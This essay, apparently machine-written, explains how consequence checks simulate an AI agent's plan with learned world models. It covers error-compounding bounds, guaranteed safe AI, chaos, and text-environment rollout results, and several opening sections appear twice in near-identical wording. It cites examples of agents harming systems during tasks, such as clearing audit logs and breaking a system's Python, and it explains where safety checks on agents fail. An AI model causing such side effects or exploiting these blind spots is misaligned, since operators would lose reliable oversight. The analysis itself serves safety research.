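# Compounding prediction error and the limits of simulating long-run consequences in AI safety checks

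## What it means to check a plan by simulating its consequences

A consequence check is a safety measure for AI systems that act on their own. Before the system carries out a plan, a separate program simulates the plan's consequences and blocks it if the simulated outcome counts as harmful. These checks matter more now that AI agents delete files, change settings and send messages on people's computers, because some of those actions are hard to undo. The simulator is usually a model learned from data, which makes small errors at every step. The protection a consequence check can give depends largely on how much those errors distort the final judgement, especially for harms that occur late.

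Take an agent that looks after a company's server. The disk is nearly full, and the agent proposes to clear the log files, the machine's running record of who did what and when. Nothing breaks. There is room on the disk again and every service keeps running. Six weeks later an auditor asks about a suspicious payment, and nobody can trace it. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *SAFEPRED*, give cleared logs and untraceable audits as an example of a long-term risk from computer-using agents, AI systems that work a computer through its ordinary interface. (The full disk and the six weeks are embellishment.)

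They also observed a case in which an agent setting up a Python project changed the version of Python that the rest of the operating system relied on. The project could now run, but package managers and critical services depended on the old version, and fixing this could require reinstalling the system. That damage follows from facts already on the machine. The logs are the harder case to foresee, because the audit fails only when another person makes a request.

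### The parts of a consequence check

The check starts from a plan, which can be a sequence of actions or a policy (a rule that picks each action based on what has happened so far). For the server, the plan might be to list the largest files, delete the logs and restart the logging service.

A world model, usually learned from data, predicts what happens next given the present state and an action. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 163 works, represents it as a probability distribution over the next state, which may also cover rewards, safety costs and events such as the end of a task. The model estimates the state from past observations, and training shapes what that estimate includes. Two situations can therefore have the same internal description even if they differ in a way that matters for safety. For example, the model might not distinguish a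 server whose logs are backed up elsewhere from one that has the only copy on its own disk.

The world model predicts one step at a time, so to simulate more steps, the check feeds each predicted state back into the model. Given the current state s₀ and the first action a₀, the model predicts the next state, ŝ₁. Given ŝ₁ and the second action, it predicts ŝ₂, and so on. The simulated future is called a rollout, and the number of steps it covers is the horizon, H. The rollout uses no observations of the real world after s₀.

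A safety specification then defines which rollouts are acceptable. It can be a formal condition, such as requiring at least one readable copy of the payment records to exist at every step, or a written policy that a language model interprets.

The check outputs a verdict, either a label of safe or unsafe or an estimated probability of harm. If the world model is probabilistic, the check can draw many rollouts of the same plan and count how many violate the specification. If 12 out of 1,000 do, the estimate is 1.2 percent, and the operator blocks the plan if that exceeds a chosen threshold. Drawing a million rollouts would give a more precise estimate of what the world model predicts, but it would not make the world model more accurate.

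A verdict of "safe" comes with two qualifications: the check found no violation within H steps, and it found none in the model. The limit of H steps would matter even if the simulator were perfect. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, gives an example with no model error, because the checker can run the program itself. The program searches the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and performs a forbidden operation only if it finds one. Goldbach's conjecture holds that no such number exists, but nobody has proved it, and test runs of ten to a million steps all pass. Pérez-Acle proves that, for a rule of the form "never do this", watching a program will eventually expose any violation, but no procedure backed by checkable evidence can clear every safe program. With a time limit, a checker can in principle decide every case, but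 the verdict covers only the steps inside the limit, and for some programs an always-correct checker has to run for nearly the whole limit to reach it. This is a worst-case result, and Pérez-Acle's simulations on 2.2 million random programs suggest that such programs are contrived, not typical.

### How it differs from rules and from inspection

A more familiar kind of check examines the action itself, without forecasting its consequences. The guardrail in *OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for computer-using agents, receives the user's instruction, the current state of the interface and the proposed action, and classifies the action as allowed, unrelated to the task or unsafe. Clearing old logs to free space would probably pass, since the user asked for housekeeping. A flat rule against deleting logs would catch it, if someone had thought to write one, but would also stop many harmless clean-ups.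 Another approach is to inspect the AI system's internal representations for signs of what it will do. This could miss the danger here, because the agent on the server doesn't intend harm and may have no information about the backups and auditors that determine whether its plan causes any.

Simulating a plan's consequences lets a checker judge the plan by its outcomes. In principle, this can catch a harmful action that nobody had thought to list, even when the agent is a black box. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) add in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that a world model may be much simpler than the policy that acts in it, as the rules of chess are simpler than a program that plays chess well. They leave open whether the world model or the policy is easier to make interpretable in any given domain.

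*What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) explains that predicting what is likely to happen differs from working out what would happen if somebody deliberately changed the conditions. A plan is a deliberate change, so checking one requires the second kind of reasoning. For example, a world model could be trained on records from many servers where careful administrators often clear the logs after copying them. The model could learn that cleared logs go with healthy machines. That is true of those records, but it would be a badly wrong forecast for an agent that cleared the logs without copying them.

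### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues propose the most ambitious version of this idea, which they call guaranteed safe AI. It is a family of approaches that give an AI system a quantitative safety guarantee, much as aircraft and nuclear plants have to meet quantitative standards. Three components produce the guarantee. A world model describes how the system's outputs affect the world. A safety specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves, relative to the world model, that the system satisfies the specification, or at least bounds the probability that it doesn't.

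In the formal definition, the world model takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what comes next. Using a set lets the model represent unknown odds, which economists call Knightian uncertainty, as well as known ones. The specification assigns each pairing of a policy and a world model a number between 0 and 1. The verifier computes or estimates that number, and the system qualifies if the result lies in a permitted range. Where nobody can predict what a person will do, the model can similarly list a class of possible behaviours, and the verifier must then establish safety for every one of them.

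The most demanding part of the definition is that the world model should include all potential future effects of the AI system and its environment that are relevant to the specification, and should err on the side of caution where feasible. How much the model must include depends on the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues do not require a complete model of the world. In their examples, software that translates code from one programming language to another needs a model of little more than the permitted inputs and what an attacker can do, while an AI that designs interventions to stabilise the climate needs a model of climate dynamics under each intervention. The server falls between these two. If its specification includes the ability to answer an audit, then backups, retention rules and the auditor's visit belong in the model.

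"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" grades world models from level 0 to level 5. At level 0 there is no world model. At level 1 it is a trained black-box simulator, at level 3 human experts have fully audited its causal structure, and at level 4 formal proofs connect it to the laws of physics. Level 5 needs no model because the specification must hold in every possible world. The paper also grades verifiers from 0 to 10, with strong guarantees beginning at level 8. A language model prompted to predict the result of a click belongs at level 1 of the world-model scale, so the guardrail that Chen and colleagues built on such predictions is far from what the paper proposes.

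Dalrymple and colleagues argue that a world model can carry its own uncertainty, and that the safety guarantee will then weaken to match. This is their reply to the objection that the world is too complex or chaotic to model accurately enough. In the simple case they give, if the model is wrong with probability at most *p* at each step, a policy proved safe over H steps in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − *p*) to the power H. With *p* at one in a thousand, that lower bound is about 90 percent after 100 steps and about 37 percent after 1,000. After 1,000 steps, the proof therefore can't rule out a 63 percent chance of failure, though the actual chance may be lower.

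They also argue that an AI that could reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans would itself be a sign that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. This argument seems weaker to me than the first reply.

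## What it means to check a plan by simulating its consequences

A consequence check is a safety measure for AI systems that act on their own. Before the system carries out a plan, a separate program simulates the plan's consequences and blocks the plan if the simulated outcome counts as harmful. These checks matter more now that AI agents delete files, change settings and send messages on people's computers, because some of those actions are hard to undo. The simulator is usually a model learned from data, which makes small errors at every step. How much protection the check can give depends largely on how badly those errors affect the final judgement, especially for harms that arrive late.

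Take an agent that looks after a company's server. The disk is nearly full, and the agent proposes to clear the log files, the machine's running record of who did what and when. Nothing breaks. There is room on the disk again and every service keeps running. Six weeks later an auditor asks about a suspicious payment, and nobody can trace it. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *SAFEPRED*, give cleared logs and untraceable audits as an example of a long-term risk from computer-using agents, AI systems that work a computer through its ordinary interface. (The full disk and the six weeks are embellishment.)

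They also describe an agent they observed, which changed the version of Python that the rest of the operating system relied on while setting up a Python project. The change looked like a harmless upgrade, but package managers and critical services depended on the old version, and fixing the damage could require reinstalling the system. That damage follows from facts already on the machine. The case of the logs is harder to foresee because the audit fails only when another person makes a request.

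### The parts of a consequence check

The check starts with a plan. This can be a sequence of actions or a policy, which is a rule that picks each action based on what has happened so far. For the server, the plan might be to list the largest files, delete the logs and restart the logging service.

The world model, usually learned from data, predicts what happens next given the present state and an action. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, define it as a probability distribution over the next state, which may also cover rewards, safety costs and events such as the end of a task. The model estimates the state from past observations, and training shapes what that estimate includes. The model can therefore represent two situations identically even though they differ in a way that matters for safety. For example, it might not distinguish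 a server whose logs are backed up elsewhere from one that holds the only copy.

The world model predicts one step at a time, so to simulate several steps, the check feeds each predicted state back into the model with the next action. The model predicts a state ŝ₁ from the current state s₀ and the first action a₀, then predicts ŝ₂ from ŝ₁ and the second action, and so on, with no real-world observations after s₀. This simulated future is called a rollout, and the number of steps it covers is the horizon, H.

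A safety specification then determines which rollouts are acceptable. It can be a formal condition, such as "at least one readable copy of the payment records exists at every step", or a written policy that a language model interprets.

The check returns either a verdict of safe or unsafe, or an estimated probability of harm. If the world model is probabilistic, the check can draw many rollouts of the same plan and count how many violate the specification. If 12 out of 1,000 do, the estimated probability is 1.2 percent, and the operator blocks the plan if that exceeds a chosen threshold. Drawing a million rollouts would give a more precise estimate of what the world model predicts, but it would not reduce the world model's own errors.

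So a verdict of "safe" means only that the check found no violation in the model within H steps. The limit of H steps would matter even if the simulator were perfect. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives an example with no model error, because the checker can run the program itself. The program searches the even numbers greater than 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and performs a forbidden operation only if it finds one. Goldbach's conjecture holds that no such number exists, but nobody has proved it, and test runs of ten to a million steps all pass.

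Pérez-Acle proves that, for a rule of the form "never do this", watching a program run will eventually expose any violation, but no procedure backed by checkable evidence can clear every safe program. With a time limit, every program can be checked in principle, but the verdict covers only the steps within the limit, and for some programs an always-correct checker must run for nearly the whole limit to reach it. This is a worst-case result, and Pérez-Acle's simulations on 2.2 million random programs suggest that such programs are contrived and far from typical.

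### How it differs from rules and from inspection

A more familiar kind of check examines the action itself. The guardrail in *OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for computer-using agents, receives the user's instruction, the current state of the interface and the proposed action, and classifies the action as allowed, unrelated to the task or unsafe, without a rollout. It would probably allow clearing old logs to free space, since the user asked for housekeeping. A flat rule against deleting logs would block this if someone had thought to write it, but would also block many harmless clean-ups. Inspecting the AI system's internal representations for signs of what it is going to do might also miss the harm, because the agent on the server means no harm and may not know about the backups and auditors that determine whether its plan causes any.

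Simulating a plan lets a checker judge it by its outcomes. In principle, this can catch a harmful action that isn't on any list of prohibited actions, and the checker doesn't need to understand how the agent works internally. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) adds that a world model may be much simpler than the policy that acts in it, as the rules of chess are simpler than a program that plays chess well. The paper leaves open which of the two is easier to make interpretable in any given domain.

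In *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, Zou (2026) explains for a general audience that predicting what is likely to happen differs from working out what would happen if somebody deliberately changed the conditions. Checking a plan requires the second, because a plan is a deliberate change. For example, a world model might be trained on the records of many servers whose careful administrators often clear their logs after copying them. The model could learn that cleared logs go with healthy machines. That is correct for those records, but it is badly wrong as a forecast for an agent that clears logs without copying them.

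### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, propose the most ambitious version of this idea. They call it guaranteed safe AI, a family of approaches in which an AI system comes with a quantitative safety guarantee, like those society already expects for aircraft and nuclear plants. The guarantee relies on three components. A world model describes how the system's outputs affect the world. A safety specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model, or at least bounds the probability that it fails to.

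In their formal definition, the world model takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what comes next. Using a set lets the model represent both known odds and Knightian uncertainty, where the odds themselves are unknown. The specification assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pairing of a policy and a world model. The verifier computes or estimates that number, and the system qualifies if the result lies in a permitted range. Where nobody can predict what a person will do, the model can similarly include a class of possible behaviours, and the verifier must establish safety for every one of them.

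Under the most demanding clause in the definition, the world model should include all potential future effects of the AI system and its environment that are relevant to the specification, and should err on the side of caution where feasible. How much the model must cover therefore depends on the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues do not require a complete model of the world. In one of their examples, software that translates code from one programming language to another, the model needs little more than the permitted inputs and a description of what an attacker can do. In another, an AI that designs interventions to stabilise the climate, it needs to cover climate dynamics under each intervention. The server falls somewhere between the two. If its specification mentions the ability to answer an audit, the model should include backups, retention rules and the auditor's visit.

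The proposal also grades world models and verifiers. World models range from level 0, where there is none, to level 5, where the specification must hold in every possible world, so no model is needed. At level 1 the model is a trained black-box simulator, at level 3 human experts have fully audited its causal structure, and at level 4 formal proofs tie it to the laws of physics. Verifiers range from level 0 to level 10, with strong guarantees starting at level 8. A language model prompted to predict the result of a click is a level 1 world model, so the guardrail that Chen and colleagues built on such predictions falls well short of what the proposal describes.

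In response to the objection that the world is too complex or chaotic to model accurately enough, Dalrymple and colleagues argue that a world model can include its own uncertainty, and that the guarantee then weakens accordingly. In their simple example, if the model is wrong with probability at most *p* at each step, then a policy proved safe over H steps in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − *p*) to the power H. If *p* is one in a thousand, that lower bound is about 90 percent after 100 steps and about 37 percent after 1,000. The plan's actual chance of failing within 1,000 steps may be lower than 63 percent, but the proof can't rule out a chance that high.

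They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated and dangerous plans reliably would itself be a sign that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. This reply is weaker, because an agent can observe the result of each step and adjust, whereas a check must be finished before the first step. A model accurate enough for acting may therefore be far too inaccurate for checking a plan. Their remaining point is that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. Writing the assumptions down is useful, but it gives no reason to think they will hold for six weeks.

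The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on this proposal. Its *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis* (2024) described a plan to build a "gatekeeper", an AI that would understand the real-world consequences of an autonomous agent's actions and keep the agent within agreed specifications. In May 2026 the programme's director, Ammann, announced in *Safeguarded AI* that the programme would change direction because timely international consensus on gatekeepers had become less likely and AI had advanced faster than expected. The agency moved £18 million that it had earmarked for fine-tuning models into tools for formal verification, and the programme, due to end in 2027, now concentrates on making society more resilient. Neither reason concerns the accuracy of simulations, so the change is poor evidence for or against them.

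### The argument against trusting long simulations

The case against relying on a consequence check for distant harms runs as follows.

1. Some serious harms come late, or come about through the responses of other people and systems.
2. To catch such a harm by simulation, a check must simulate as far ahead as the harm.
3. Rollout error grows with the horizon and with branching, the multiplication of possible futures through chance, the agent's later choices and other agents' responses.
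4. Beyond some horizon the error makes the verdict uninformative: harmful and harmless plans come out looking much alike.
5. So a verdict of "safe" on a plan whose harms would be of this kind deserves little trust.

The argument has some direct support, though each of its premises can fail. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) reports that world-model predictions are unreliable for safety-critical risks, especially over longer horizons. Chen and colleagues considered explicit multi-step rollouts unreliable and avoided them in their guardrail.

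The first claim is hard to deny in general, since the logs alone are enough evidence for it, but it can be false for a particular job. For example, any damage done by a robot arm in a locked cage happens within seconds, so a horizon of a few seconds covers nearly everything its operators have to fear.

Premise 2 fails when an early state reveals the later harm. The audit collapses in week six, but the plan's second action destroys the last copy of the records. If the specification forbids destroying the only copy of a record, the check has to predict only two steps instead of six weeks. But somebody must know beforehand that missing records matter, which moves the check partway back towards a list of rules. Harms that depend on other people's reactions, such as a price war set off by a price cut, may have no early sign this clear.

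Whether error grows, as premise 3 states, depends on the system. Some systems damp small differences. A room with a working thermostat settles at about the same temperature whatever the error in the first reading, so a rollout of it can run for a long time without drifting. Branching can also be harmless if the branches lead to similar outcomes. However, Wang and colleagues point out that optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. An agent that searches for plans with good simulated outcomes may therefore encounter larger errors than the model's average accuracy suggests.

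Premise 4 infers useless verdicts from wrong predictions, but a prediction can be wrong in many details and still support a correct verdict. A rollout may get every file name and timestamp in week six wrong and still be right that no logs exist. A mostly accurate prediction can also lead to a wrong verdict. Wang and colleagues imagine a robot approaching an obstacle that it can no longer see. Its internal state loses the obstacle's location, so the model predicts a clear path and the planner selects it. Nearly everything in the prediction is accurate except whether the path is clear, which determines the verdict.

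Even if all four premises hold, the conclusion should be drawn carefully, because a verdict is rarely the only safeguard. The operator may keep backups, or may have prevented the agent from permanently deleting anything. Most plans to tidy a disk are also harmless, and a "safe" verdict from a check that cannot distinguish harmless plans from harmful ones gives the operator no reason to be more or less confident than before.

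## How prediction error grows along a single simulated path

Premise 3 of the argument against long simulations was that rollout error grows with the horizon and with branching. The effect of the horizon is simpler to study, because it takes only one starting state, one fixed sequence of actions and one simulated path to compare with the path the real system would follow. How fast the two paths diverge depends on how wrong the world model is at each step and, usually more, on how much the system amplifies or shrinks small differences.

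### A bound on the error

Let e(t) be the distance between the predicted state and the true state after t steps. The rollout starts from the true state, so e(0) is zero, and the first prediction is off by at most the one-step error, ε. Every later step adds error in two ways. The model makes a new mistake of up to ε, and it makes its prediction from a state that is already wrong. The dynamics may shrink the old mistake or stretch it, but they can't multiply it by more than the expansion factor, L. So:

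e(t+1) ≤ L·e(t) + ε

After two steps the error is at most ε + Lε, after three it is at most ε + Lε + L²ε, and after H steps the terms add up to:

e(H) ≤ ε(L^H − 1)/(L − 1)

When L is exactly 1, the sum is just ε times H.

Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, proved this bound for systems that involve chance. L is called the Lipschitz constant. In these systems, the prediction and the truth are both probability distributions, and the proof measures the gap between them by the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose a vehicle jumps one metre left or right at random, and the model predicts jumps of 1.01 metres. The two distributions share no outcomes, so total variation, a measure based on overlap, gives the largest error possible. The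 Wasserstein distance is one centimetre, which is closer to what most people would mean by the error.

The error bound holds with either the model's expansion factor L or the real system's, so we can use the smaller of the two. The model's L applies if we compare the rollout with what the model would have predicted from the true state. The system's L applies if we instead compare the rollout with where the real system would have gone from the predicted state.

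Asadi and colleagues show that the bound is tight for a deterministic linear model. In other systems the actual error can be much lower, because L is a worst case over all states and errors in opposite directions partly cancel. The bound also assumes that ε holds for every state and action, which becomes a problem further on.

Suppose the state is a vehicle's position in metres and the model misplaces it by up to one centimetre per step, so ε = 0.01. The largest errors that the bound allows, in metres, are:

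| Expansion factor | After 10 steps | After 50 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| L = 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| L = 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| L = 1.1 | 0.16 | 11.6 | about 1,380 |

With L = 0.9, the error levels off and never exceeds ε/(1 − L), which is ten centimetres, however long the rollout runs. With L = 1, old errors persist unchanged and each step adds a new one, so the total error grows linearly. With L = 1.1, the error grows exponentially, and after 100 steps the vehicle's predicted position may be off by more than a kilometre.

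The first column of results shows that the three systems differ by less than ten centimetres after ten steps. A developer who tests a world model for ten steps and sees an error of seven centimetres can't tell from that error whether a 100-step rollout will be accurate or useless.

Errors grow faster still in any quantity that adds up along the path, such as money spent. With L = 1, the position error at step t is at most t centimetres. If each metre of error puts that step's cost off by one dollar, the total can be wrong by about 13 dollars after 50 steps and 50 dollars after 100. Doubling the horizon roughly quadruples the error. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls this kind of error, which grows with the square of the horizon, a major issue of model learning, and attributes it mainly to training an unconstrained model on prediction loss.

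### What a better model buys

How much a more accurate model helps depends on L. Suppose the check can tolerate an error of one metre. With L = 1.1 and ε = 0.01, the bound reaches one metre after about 25 steps. A model ten times as accurate extends this to about 48 steps, and a model a hundred times as accurate to about 72. Each tenfold improvement adds about 24 steps and may require a lot of data and computing.

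With L = 1, the same improvement takes the usable horizon from 100 steps to 1,000. With L = 0.9, the improvement isn't needed because the error never gets near a metre.

Since the bound uses the smaller L, a developer might instead constrain the model so that it never stretches differences much. Asadi and colleagues found that controlling the Lipschitz constant of neural-network models helped. This works when the model stretches differences more than the real system does, as an unconstrained neural network easily can, but it doesn't change how much the real system stretches them. If the real system moves two positions from ten metres apart to eleven, a model with L = 0.9 must still predict that they end up no more than nine metres apart. At least one of its two predictions is then wrong by a metre or more, which makes ε a hundred times larger.

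### Stable and unstable systems in experiments

Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022), in *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, tested learned models on systems whose stability they could set. Their main system has three state variables, and each new state is a linear mixture of the old state and the action, plus a little noise. They varied its eigenvalue, the factor by which the system multiplies a disturbance per step in the long run. At 0.01 a disturbance vanishes almost at once, and above 1 it grows without limit. For each eigenvalue they trained small neural networks on 100 recorded trajectories and tested them on 100 others. At each step, the networks received their own predictions and the recorded actions as input.

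For stable systems, the error soon settled to a steady value rather than compounding. As the eigenvalue approached 1, accuracy fell quickly, and above 1 the predictions diverged so fast that computing the error became impractical.

These experiments also show how pessimistic a worst-case bound can be. A system may amplify a difference for a step or two before shrinking it. By one standard measure (the largest row sum of the matrix that defines the system), these systems could amplify a difference up to threefold in a single step. The bound with L = 3 grows enormous within a dozen steps, but the measured error levelled off whenever the eigenvalue was safely below 1.

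When Lambert and colleagues enlarged the state from 3 variables to 81 and let the one-step stretching grow with it, errors compounded rapidly. When they capped the stretching, the additional variables raised the general level of error but not its rate of growth. Noise had a similar effect. This is mildly encouraging for safety checks on computers, because having a hundred thousand files doesn't by itself make a server hard to simulate far ahead.

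The team then studied three simulated robots: a cart that balances a pole (cartpole), an arm that reaches for a point (reacher) and a small four-rotor drone (quadrotor). The shape and size of the error varied widely between robots, and no type of model was the most accurate on all three. On the linear system, changing the size of the network or adding data beyond the first ten or so trajectories made little difference. Lambert and colleagues conclude that the system's own dynamics often matter substantially more than the model's design or training. They also found that errors often level off, but usually only after the predictions have become useless for control.

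These are old networks, with two hidden layers of about 250 units each, and the finding about model design covers only the designs tested. The finding about dynamics applies better to newer models, because the arithmetic is the same for a model of any size.

The result most relevant to consequence checks is in an appendix. In the main experiments, the models received the actions the robot had actually taken. When the researchers instead let the robot's controller choose each action from the predicted state, the error rose about tenfold on all three robots. An error in the predicted state changes the next action, which adds further error to the next state. Anyone who checks a policy before it runs has this problem, because there are no recordings of actions the agent has not yet taken. Accuracy figures based on recorded actions therefore overstate how accurate a model will be in such checks.

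### Drift away from the training data

The bound uses the same ε for every state. Developers measure ε on test data, which usually resemble the training data, but a rollout may move into states that don't. After a slightly wrong prediction, the model has to continue from a state that the real system might never have produced and that no recorded data contain, so its next error is likely to be larger.

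A small change to the recursion shows what this can do. Suppose the one-step error is ε near the training data and rises by 0.2 metres for every metre that the predicted state lies away from them. If the true path stays within the data, the predicted state is never more than e(t) away, and the recursion becomes:

e(t+1) ≤ (L + 0.2)·e(t) + ε

A real system with L = 0.9 now has the bound of a system with L = 1.1. After 50 steps the guaranteed limit has gone from ten centimetres to 11.6 metres, although the real system is as stable as before. (If the model's own L is also below 1 everywhere, the other comparison in the proof by Asadi and colleagues still caps the error, which is a second reason to keep a model smooth.)

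Asadi and colleagues credit papers by Talvitie from 2014 and 2017 with showing that model error leads to poor long-range predictions and ineffective planning, and they cite Venkatraman, Hebert and Bagnell (2015) for the same phenomenon outside reinforcement learning. Venkatraman and his co-authors proposed a remedy based on imitation learning, where a learner that copies an expert also needs practice recovering from its own mistakes. The developer trains the model on states it predicted itself, with the real next state as the target. The training then covers more of the states that a rollout visits, but only for the kinds of rollout the developer included.

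More recently, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Word to World*, trained a language model to simulate text environments by predicting how they respond to each action. They let various AI agents act in the simulation, then replayed the same actions in the real environment. Their consistency ratio is the success rate of the replayed actions divided by the agent's success rate when it works in the real environment from the start. A ratio of 1 means that plans made in the simulation succeed as often as those made in the real environment.

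In SciWorld, a game of simple science experiments, one world model learned only from the behaviour of a strong agent, GPT-4o. When the weaker GPT-4o-mini used that world model, the ratio was 0.49. With the same amount of training data drawn from four different agents, none of them GPT-4o-mini, the ratio rose to 0.81. The weaker agent took actions that GPT-4o seldom took, so the first model had little basis for predicting their results. But for Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the four agents that supplied the mixed data, the ratio fell from 0.87 to 0.75.

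Here the unfamiliar states come from unfamiliar behaviour rather than accumulated error, but the model's predictions are equally unreliable in both cases. This is a problem for safety checks because seriously harmful plans are rare in the records of well-run systems, so a rollout of one may leave the training data at its first step, before any error has compounded. This happens with the agent that clears its logs without copying them if every administrator in the records copied them first.

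### The limit that chaos sets

So far the rollout has started from exactly the right state. Now suppose that the model is perfect, with ε = 0, but that the measurement of the starting state is off by e(0). The bound becomes:

e(H) ≤ L^H·e(0)

With L = 1.1, an initial error of one centimetre can grow to a metre after about 48 steps. Measuring the starting position to within a tenth of a millimetre extends that to about 97 steps. As before, each tenfold reduction in error adds about 24 steps, but this time a better model can't help.

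In a chaotic system, tiny differences grow exponentially even though the system stays within a limited range. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz published the standard example in 1963, a drastically simplified model of moving air made up of three short equations. Its path circles one of two regions for a while, then crosses to the other, and a minute change at the start alters when it crosses.

Lambert and colleagues trained a network on 100 noise-free simulated paths of this system. On new paths, the error rose and then oscillated at a level set by the distance between the two regions, instead of growing to infinity. In one example they plot, the prediction tends to run ahead of the true path and doesn't diverge rapidly.

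An error that levels off like this is much less reassuring than the stable vehicle's ten-centimetre limit. When the error is as large as the distance between the two regions, we can no longer tell from the rollout which one the system is in. The rollout is still a plausible path, and its averages over a long stretch may remain about right, but its forecast for a particular moment is hardly better than a guess.

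Weather forecasting is a familiar example, with the limit for detailed day-to-day forecasts commonly put at around two weeks. AI weather models learn from decades of past weather, and many of them produce forecasts as other rollouts do, by feeding each prediction back in as input for the next. Better training can reduce the part of the forecast error that comes from the model, but it doesn't change the atmosphere's sensitivity to its starting state. A learned model can even underestimate that sensitivity if training has smoothed out the small disturbances that grow fastest. Forecasts from a hundred slightly different starting states would then stay too close together, and a forecaster who took their agreement for certainty would be overconfident. A consequence check that relies on agreement among many rollouts can be overconfident for the same reason.

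A long forecast can fail because the model is poor, because the starting state is uncertain, or both. More training data can lower the model's error, ε, and better sensors can lower the error in the starting state, e(0). Most of what happens inside a computer isn't chaotic. Uncertainty about a server is more often about a fact of its present state, such as whether a backup exists, and a single query might resolve it.

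### Long rollouts of text environments

Distances and expansion factors describe prediction errors about vehicles and weather better than errors about files, accounts and messages, because a file either exists or doesn't. A rollout can describe a file in the wrong words without affecting later steps, but if it gets one fact wrong, every prediction that depends on that fact can be wrong too. Measured rollouts in text environments do considerably better than exponential error growth would suggest.

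Li and colleagues fine-tuned a language model with seven billion parameters, small by current standards, on tens of thousands of recorded trajectories per environment. Across seven agents, the consistency ratio averaged 0.96 for household tasks, 0.91 for science experiments and 0.92 for text adventures, all of which are structured environments. It averaged 0.67 in WebShop, a simulated online shop with a large and varied catalogue.

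Results in the science game are far from what simple compounding would produce. The model's next-step predictions matched the real response exactly 98.6 percent of the time. If mismatches were independent and any one of them ruined a rollout, only about half of all 50-step rollouts would survive. In the text adventures, only 71 percent of predictions matched exactly, yet plans still transferred at 0.92. Many of the mismatches must have been harmless, such as a different description of the same room.

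These good results depend on several conditions:

- Developers had fine-tuned the model on the environment in question. With three examples in the prompt and no fine-tuning, the best general-purpose model that Li and colleagues tried in the science game predicted 73 percent of next steps exactly.
- In the household and science environments the model received a full description of the starting state.
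- The ratio measures whether tasks succeed, so a rollout can score well while getting wrong many things that the task doesn't depend on. A side effect on somebody else's files would be one of them.

In WebShop, the world model failed because it couldn't generate realistic search results, and everything after the search depended on them. When the researchers started the rollout with real search results, consistency for the GPT-4o agent rose from 56 percent to nearly 100 percent.

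*Masked Diffusion Language Models are Strong and Steerable Text-Based World Models* (Deshpande, 2026), from the company Patronus AI, followed rollouts further. It compares an ordinary language model, which writes from left to right, with a masked diffusion model, which starts from a blanked-out text and fills it in over several passes. Automatic checks compared each predicted response with the known state of the environment. The diffusion model's pass rate fell from 96.8 percent in the first five turns to 91.7 percent in turns beyond the 25th, while the ordinary model's fell from 96.1 to 89.4 percent.

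That is a gentle decline, although the failure rate grew more than two and a half times in both cases. The figures also describe single turns. If one turn in twenty fails, independently of the rest, only about a fifth of 30-turn rollouts contain no failure. The models' prompts also supplied the current environment state, such as the room, the visible objects and what the agent was carrying. In AppWorld, a set of simulated phone apps, ordinary code looked up the exact records that a search should return, and the model only had to format them. Errors have little opportunity to compound when the model receives the correct state at every turn. Deshpande claims only "bounded drift", which seems right to me.

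In some rollouts, errors led to further errors. In one, the simulated environment let an agent pick up the same thermometer three times in 17 turns. In another, it returned a timeout for every retry after one command failed, although the real command would have worked.

*Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, October 2026) directly tests the effect of feeding a model's predictions back into it. The paper compares a recursive model, which predicts one step at a time from its own last prediction, with a direct model, which reads the whole list of actions and predicts the final result directly. The paper's own method, structured reasoning, also reads all the actions at once, but for each action it writes a set of small edits to a description of the state. Ordinary code then applies the edits, so facts that no action affects carry over unchanged.

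To keep the comparison fair, they predict the same final observation from one step before it, two steps before it and so on up to ten. In the science game, the scores for getting the facts right, out of 100, were:

| Method | 1 step ahead | 5 steps ahead | 10 steps ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive, from the raw history | 94.5 | 84.7 | 73.7 |
| Recursive, from a written summary of the state | 93.3 | 88.6 | 85.4 |
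| Direct, from the raw history | 97.0 | 91.2 | 79.6 |
| Structured reasoning | 96.4 | 92.5 | 89.4 |

The direct model doesn't use its own predictions as input, yet it lost 17 points between one step and ten. The recursive model that works from the same raw history lost 21, so most of the decline in these two models can't come from compounding error. A distant result is harder to predict because more has happened in between. Having the recursive model keep an explicit summary of the state helped more than switching to direct prediction did.

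Recursion hurt accuracy more in Jericho, a collection of text adventures, where the recursive model's average error in the game score grew from 0.2 points at one step to 4.7 at twenty. With structured reasoning, the error started higher, at 1.3 points, but reached only 2.2.

The team also inserted an invented loss of $5,000 a week into the description of the starting state in CEO-Bench, a simulated company. This lowered the recursive model's score by 8 to 14 points at every horizon. The drop neither faded nor grew sharply at longer horizons, much as an early error behaves when L is about 1. With structured reasoning, the average drop was under 2 points, and it was close to zero at ten steps.

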